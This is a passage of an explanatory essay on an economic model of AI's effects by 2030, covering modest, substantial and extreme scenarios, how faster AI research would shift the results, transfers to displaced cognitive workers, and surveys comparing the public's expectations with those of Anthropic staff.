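The work people still do limits how much partial automation can speed up research. If AI did half of all research work instantly, and the rest took people as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. The weak-link problem therefore also applies inside an AI company. To speed up research further, AI would have to take over or help with the remaining work.

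An AI company could also expand its research much faster than GDP grows, for instance by running more AI agents, and the model's research budget has no room for that. (AI research is only part of national research, so the total wouldn't have to grow as fast.)

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes two views of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers see the early stages of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964. Others see an ordinary improvement in tools, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. A single speed-up would be consistent with either view. A better tool could speed up research once, while the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion would keep speeding it up.

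### What faster AI research would change

In the model, faster AI research means higher paths for m (AI's reach) and a (its gain per instance). If both advanced twice as fast from mid-2026 in the substantial scenario, by January 2030 m would be 0.47 instead of 0.30, and a would be 0.55 instead of 0.45. If nothing else changed, the TFP gain would rise from 0.029 to 0.055. With workers moving freely and no new ideas, output per worker would be about 15 percent above the no-AI path instead of 9 percent, and the cognitive employment target would be down 8 percent instead of 5 percent.

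That is a big change, but still far from the extreme scenario, where the TFP gain is 0.122. Much of the difference comes from diffusion, which stays at 0.40 in this example. Raising it to 0.60 would add about as much to TFP as doubling the speed of AI progress did. Faster research inside AI companies doesn't by itself lead a hospital to change how it keeps records, though better products would probably help.

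Expecting AI to speed up AI research is therefore a reason to choose higher values of m and a. The extreme scenario already assumes that AI helps to improve itself, so it doesn't need an added research bonus. The expectation gives little reason to change ψ or ρ, since an AI that improves quickly could still work alongside people or create new tasks for them.

Faster AI research also does not change the capital supply elasticity or the labor market's frictions, which the user sets. An office worker who needs a year to find a job in another occupation would still need a year, and more people would be looking. If AI research sped up robotics enough to automate physical work before 2030, the model could not represent this automation with any setting of m or a, because it confines AI to cognitive tasks.

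## The three scenarios and what the public expects

Korinek and colleagues run all three scenarios through the same equations, so every difference between the columns below comes from the inputs.

| January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, % from no-AI path | 0 | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth, % per year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labor share, % of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
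| Wage in cognitive occupations, % from no-AI path | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in other occupations, % from no-AI path | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Cognitive employment, % since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, % | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Total labor income, % from no-AI path | 0 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
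| Total capital income, % from no-AI path | 0 | +3.1 | +18.9 | +81.4 |

In the three scenarios, AI raises GDP by 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent. Without AI, the economy would take about ten months, four years or fourteen years to grow that much. According to the figures Brown charted, AI adds about $0.5 trillion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion to a yearly GDP of $33.6 trillion.

The modest scenario would be hard to notice, and Anthropic compares it to the arrival of the internet. In the substantial scenario, growth of 5.4 percent exceeds the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7 percent in 1999), and the labor share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment is 4.6 percent, an ordinary rate. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows 15.4 percent a year, faster than it ever has in peacetime, and doubles in four and a half years. Unemployment reaches 11.9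 percent, compared with an annual peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

### What separates the scenarios, and when

AI's average cost saving across all labor tasks (mda) grows by a factor of about 4.5 from the modest scenario to the substantial one, and by about the same factor from the substantial scenario to the extreme one. The GDP gap grows similarly, fivefold and then fourfold.

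Between the modest and substantial scenarios, diffusion doubles, while AI's reach and the gain per instance each grow by half. Between the substantial and extreme scenarios, the gain per instance changes most, growing by nearly 80 percent, compared with two thirds for reach and a half for diffusion. The choice between the first two scenarios therefore depends mainly on how fast firms adopt AI, while the choice between the last two also depends heavily on how much better AI gets.

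Losses of cognitive jobs grow more than GDP from one scenario to the next, because the automation share rises and fewer new tasks appear. They increase about eightfold from the first scenario to the second and more than fivefold from the second to the third. Unemployment among cognitive workers rises by about half and then quadruples, because ordinary quits can cover a reduction in staff only when it is slow.

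Korinek and colleagues say the three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. The scenarios share a starting point, and AI use grows from a very small base. Even in the extreme scenario, AI performs only a quarter as many task instances in January 2028 as in January 2030.

The paper's equations give rough estimates of GDP over time. With workers moving freely and no new ideas, GDP in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios is about 0.9, 2.6 and 8 percent above the no-AI path in January 2028, and 1.6, 9 and 43 percent above it two years later. About a sixth of the final gap between the modest and extreme scenarios is therefore present at the start of 2028, which would be enough to tell those two apart. Telling the modest scenario from the substantial one would be much harder, since they would differ by less than 2 percent of GDP and nobody can observe the no-AI path.

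### Fast AI and disruptive AI

In the extreme scenario, AI advances and spreads faster, and a given amount of AI also harms workers more, because more of it is automation, no new tasks appear and people take longer to change occupations. The headline results don't show how much each of these two changes contributes.

Proposition 1, the paper's exact solution for an economy where workers move freely, can partly separate the effects of a scenario's pace from those of its automation share and reinstatement ratio. The table below combines the pace of one scenario (m, d and a) with the other two values from another. It leaves out unemployment and new ideas.

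| Pace | Automation and new tasks | Output per worker | Average wage | Labor share | Cognitive employment target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Substantial | +9% | +1.7% | 56.1% | −5% |
| Substantial | Extreme | +12% | −0.4% | 53.3% | −7% |
| Extreme | Substantial | +32% | +13.5% | 51.6% | −14% |
| Extreme | Extreme | +43% | +6.5% | 44.6% | −23% |

The faster pace of AI progress accounts for most of the extra output in the extreme scenario. At that pace, moving to the harsher automation settings still adds 11 points to output, because automated work needs a lot of capital, but it also halves the average wage gain. Combining the extreme pace with the substantial scenario's milder automation settings would make the economy nearly as rich as in the extreme scenario and leave workers much better off, though many would still have to move out of cognitive work.

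We have some reason to expect the two changes to happen together. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would likely require self-improving AI, and a system that capable could probably do more work without a human. But one could happen without the other, so a reader can find the pace plausible without accepting the disruption.

### Earlier forecasts and the reviewers' doubts

Korinek and colleagues chose scenarios that roughly span the published predictions. They match the modest scenario to Acemoglu's estimate and to OECD figures from 2024 and 2025. They compare the substantial scenario to 2023 forecasts from banks and consultancies, such as the Goldman Sachs estimate by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. At that rate, output per worker would be 8.3 percent higher after a little over five years than it would have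 been without AI. Growth is much faster by the end of the substantial scenario, when GDP is growing 3.4 percentage points faster than normal.

The paper also lists the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2025 projection beside the substantial scenario. This seems wrong, because Penn Wharton projected a GDP gain of only about 1.5 percent by 2035, which fits the modest scenario on a slower schedule. Forecasts do range widely, but fewer of them fall in the middle than the paper suggests.

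(All of these forecasts are now history. Their authors were judging weaker AI than exists today, so agreement with them says little about whether a scenario is likely.)

No mainstream forecast matches the extreme scenario. The paper instead compares it to work on growth after AI reaches human level, including Epoch AI's GATE model and *AI 2027*, a narrative of how AI might take off. This fits some reviewers' view that the scenario is better read as a thought experiment. The scenario requires three changes together, any one of which might happen. Use must rise from 10 to 60 percent of the instances of affected tasks in three and a half years, while AI's reach more than triples and the saving from each use nearly doubles.

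Other reviewers thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show, and they have a good case on at least one input. The scenario keeps the gain per instance at 0.30 until 2030, which means AI would save people no more time per instance than it does now. That assumption is much harder to believe than slow adoption.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. Total labor income is therefore 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60 of no-AI GDP, about the same as without AI. Adding up the pay of the two groups directly gives the 0.5 percent rise in the first table. Capital income is 81 percent higher, so nearly all of the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital.

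Workers as a group break even, but cognitive workers lose income. Without AI, they would earn 62.4 percent of labor's 60 percent share of GDP, or 37.4 percent of GDP. With AI, their total pay is 31 percent lower, a loss equal to 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP. Because GDP is 32.4 percent larger with AI, a transfer of 11.6 / 1.324 ≈ 9 percent of that larger GDP would make up the loss. Korinek and colleagues point out that this is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and that no society has made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology.

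They add that everyone else would still be more than 20 percent ahead, which is too cautious. If no-AI GDP is 100, the economy produces 132.4 and cognitive workers get their 37.4 back. That leaves 95 for everyone else, who would have had 62.6 without AI, so they are about 52 percent ahead. (The lower figure looks like 32.4 minus 11.6, but the 32.4 already takes the cognitive workers' loss into account.)

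However, comparing the loss with the gain in GDP makes compensation look cheaper than it is. The extreme scenario needs 56.3 percent more capital, and renting it at the ordinary price costs 0.563 × 40 = 22.5 percent of no-AI GDP. That rent covers wear and tear and pays a normal return to the savers who financed the capital. Beyond that, owners of capital gain about 10 percent of no-AI GDP, and workers in other occupations gain about 12 percent. A compensating transfer of 11.6 percent would take roughly half of these two gains combined. A government could also tax the 22.5 percent paid in rent, but investors who expected the tax would build less capital, which would reduce wages.

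Helping only the people who need it would cost less than 9 percent of GDP, however, because that figure restores the pay of cognitive occupations, including pay that used to go to people who have since left for other jobs. By January 2030, roughly 5 percent of the labor force has moved this way, into occupations where pay is up by a third. Leaving them out lowers the transfer to about 6 or 7 percent of GDP.

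The size of the transfer matters less than its share of what AI adds to GDP. That share would be about 7 percent in the modest scenario, 21 percent in the substantial one and 36 percent in the extreme one. The paper also combines the substantial scenario's pace with the extreme scenario's disruption and scarce capital. In that case, the transfer is smaller than in the extreme scenario, but it would take 84 percent of the gain because GDP rises only 7.2 percent.

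Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute told NPR that the tax revenue from such fast growth could give governments room to help displaced workers that is "unimaginable today" (Fortune, 2026). That argument holds for the extreme scenario but not for the case with scarce capital.

Tabarrok argues, correctly, that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income, and he cites the calculation 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60 as support. When he extended the scenarios to ten years, only the modest one required a net transfer to keep workers as a group as well off as without AI. But the extreme scenario is weaker support than it looks, because its break-even result depends on the capital supply elasticity, ε. In the paper's reruns, total labor income would be about 17 percent lower than without AI if ε were 1, and about 17 percent higher if capital were unlimited.

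He also thinks the paper makes adjustment look too hard, partly because many occupations can shrink without anyone retraining. An accountant can retire, and a young person can choose nursing instead of accounting. He concedes that this turnover won't do much by 2030. His ten-year run allows more time for this, but it also assumes another decade without capable robots.

A second way to help workers is to tax their pay less and consumption more. If labor's share of consumption is 45 percent, like its share of income, workers would pay back 45 cents of each dollar of tax shifted from pay to consumption and keep the other 55 cents. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would leave them better off by 2.75 percent of GDP. This would help workers in general, including electricians who are already doing very well, but it would do little for people with no pay to tax. Tabarrok accepts that the unemployed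 would still need payments.

His last reason is that governments have moved quickly before. US unemployment benefits briefly reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain made a one-time payment of around 5 percent of GDP to compensate slaveowners for abolition. These examples show that large transfers are possible, but cognitive workers would need 6 to 9 percent of GDP every year until they found other work.

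### What the survey asked

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed the public to find out which scenario people's expectations resemble. The polling firm Morning Consult interviewed 10,980 US adults for them between 11 and 23 August 2026. Respondents answered five questions about AI and jobs instead of forecasting GDP, and the researchers turned each answer into a parameter of the model.

| Question | Rule for the parameter | Median | Middle half of answers |
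|---|---|---|---|
| Which of eight tasks will AI do as well as a professional by 2030? | m = share of tasks × 0.95 × 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| What share of the tasks AI can do will people regularly use it for at work? | d = midpoint of the chosen range | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| Will AI do each of five tasks alone or with workers? | ψ = average score: alone 1, mostly AI with workers checking ½, mostly workers with AI helping 0 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
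| How long does a task that suits AI take with it? | a = log of the speed-up | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 |
| How many months will a displaced worker need to find a job in a new occupation? | μ = 0.17 × 3 / months | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 |

The eight tasks range from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery, with bookkeeping and a working software product in between. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of them by 2030, which gives m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44, between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The median expectation for AI use matches the substantial scenario, while the one for automation is close to the modest scenario. The median expected job search is about eight months.

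Public opinion varies widely. Thirty-nine percent of respondents expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent say it never will. About 30 percent report that AI saves no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent say it cuts the time at least in half.

Some of the conversions are rough. Each of the eight tasks counts for about 12 percent of knowledge work, so a Nobel-level discovery adds as much to AI's reach as all routine emails and documents do. A respondent who expects AI to do most of every task while workers check it gets an automation share of 0.5. The model then treats half of AI's work as having no human involved, even though the respondent expected workers to check all of it.

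A bigger problem is that respondents estimated how much time today's AI saves, but their answers are used as the gain per instance in 2030. The economies implied by the survey therefore leave out any improvement in time savings before 2030, even for respondents who expect AI to be winning Nobel Prizes. This probably makes the implied GDP gains too low, although asking only about tasks that suit AI pushes them up.

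On the task list, the median cognitive worker estimates that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. Asked about their own working hours, a question the main calculation doesn't use, cognitive workers give a median of 27 percent. This gap should worry users of the survey more than any other result. Korinek and colleagues say such a pattern is common in surveys about new technology.

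The two answers can't both be right for the whole group. With the public's other median answers and free movement of workers, a reach of 71 percent raises output per worker by about 11 percent, and a reach of 27 percent raises it by about 4 percent. People know their own jobs better than they know bookkeeping or science, which favors the lower number, but they may also overrate how hard their own work is to replace. The survey can't settle this, but if we trust people's answers about their own jobs, the public's expectations fall between the modest and substantial scenarios.

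### What the answers imply

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all the questions required to run it. Half of the sample were excluded because they had answered about 2027 instead of 2030, and many of the rest because they had chosen "not sure" at least once.

| January 2030 | Median respondent | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, % from no-AI path | +8.6 | +3 to +19 |
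| GDP growth, % per year | 5.3 | 3 to 10 |
| Average wage, % from no-AI path | +2.6 | 0 to +13 |
| Labor share, % of income | 57.2 | 55 to 59 |
| Cognitive employment, % since mid-2026 | −4.2 | −9 to −1 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 4.6 | 4 to 6 |

These medians are very close to the substantial scenario, but partly by coincidence. The public expects AI to reach more work than that scenario assumes, but to automate a smaller share of that work. Multiplying the median answers gives 8.3 percent of labor's tasks automated (0.44 × 0.40 × 0.47), compared with 9 percent in the scenario. The researchers also used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, such as the number of new tasks and the supply of capital, so respondents couldn't say if they expected AI to create as many tasks as it automates.

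In the explorer, Anthropic writes that the typical respondent's answers to the same survey imply a GDP 10 percent above the no-AI path, not 8.6 percent. The 8.6 is the median of 3,259 separate results. The 10 probably comes from taking the median answer to each question and running the model once, which is how the paper's introduction describes the exercise. This is consistent with Proposition 1, where the median answers give about 10.8 percent more output per worker before subtracting the output lost to extra unemployment.

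The two methods can differ because AI's reach, use and time savings are multiplied together. For example, one person might expect AI to reach a lot of work and be used heavily, but save no time. Another might expect wide reach and big savings, but little use. A third might expect heavy use and big savings, but on very little work. The median answer to every question is "a lot," yet none of the three expects AI to raise productivity much. The 8.6 figure is the better summary of what individuals believe, because 10 is based on a combination of answers that any one person may not have given.

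Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter gave answers that imply a GDP gain of 3 percent or less, while another quarter's answers imply a gain of 19 percent or more. According to Anthropic, around 10 percent hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

### The same questions for Anthropic's staff

In October, the same five economists published a comparison with people who work on AI every day. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, set the public's answers beside those of Anthropic's own staff, 91 percent of whom expect a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. (A piece on Anthropic's *Economics* page, "Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future," appears from its title to cover the same comparison.)

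*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, says that Anthropic staff and the public answered mostly the same questions. The staff survey had 1,334 respondents. When run through the model, their answers imply median GDP growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the public. The typical Anthropic employee's answers therefore imply faster growth than the scenario some reviewers took for a thought experiment. The company stresses that these are employees' views, not its plans or official forecasts.

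Beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap in growth, as 박 notes from the study's appendix. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 percent say it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59 percent of the staff. Since that question is about AI today, much of the gap between 5.4 and 17.1 percent may reflect the two groups' current work rather than their expectations about the future. A company full of programmers with unlimited access to its own AI is an unusual place to measure time savings. The staff may already work the way the rest of the economy will by 2030, but if their work simply suits AI better than most, their answers are a poor guide to time savings in a hospital or a school.

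Among both the public and the staff, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues find that the link is about equally strong in the two groups. This suggests that the groups disagree more about AI itself than about how the job market would respond to it.

The public's answers also look fairly stable. Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, after the scenarios came out, and the implied growth rate was 5.6 percent. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 changed the most, rising from 39 to 44 percent in about a month.
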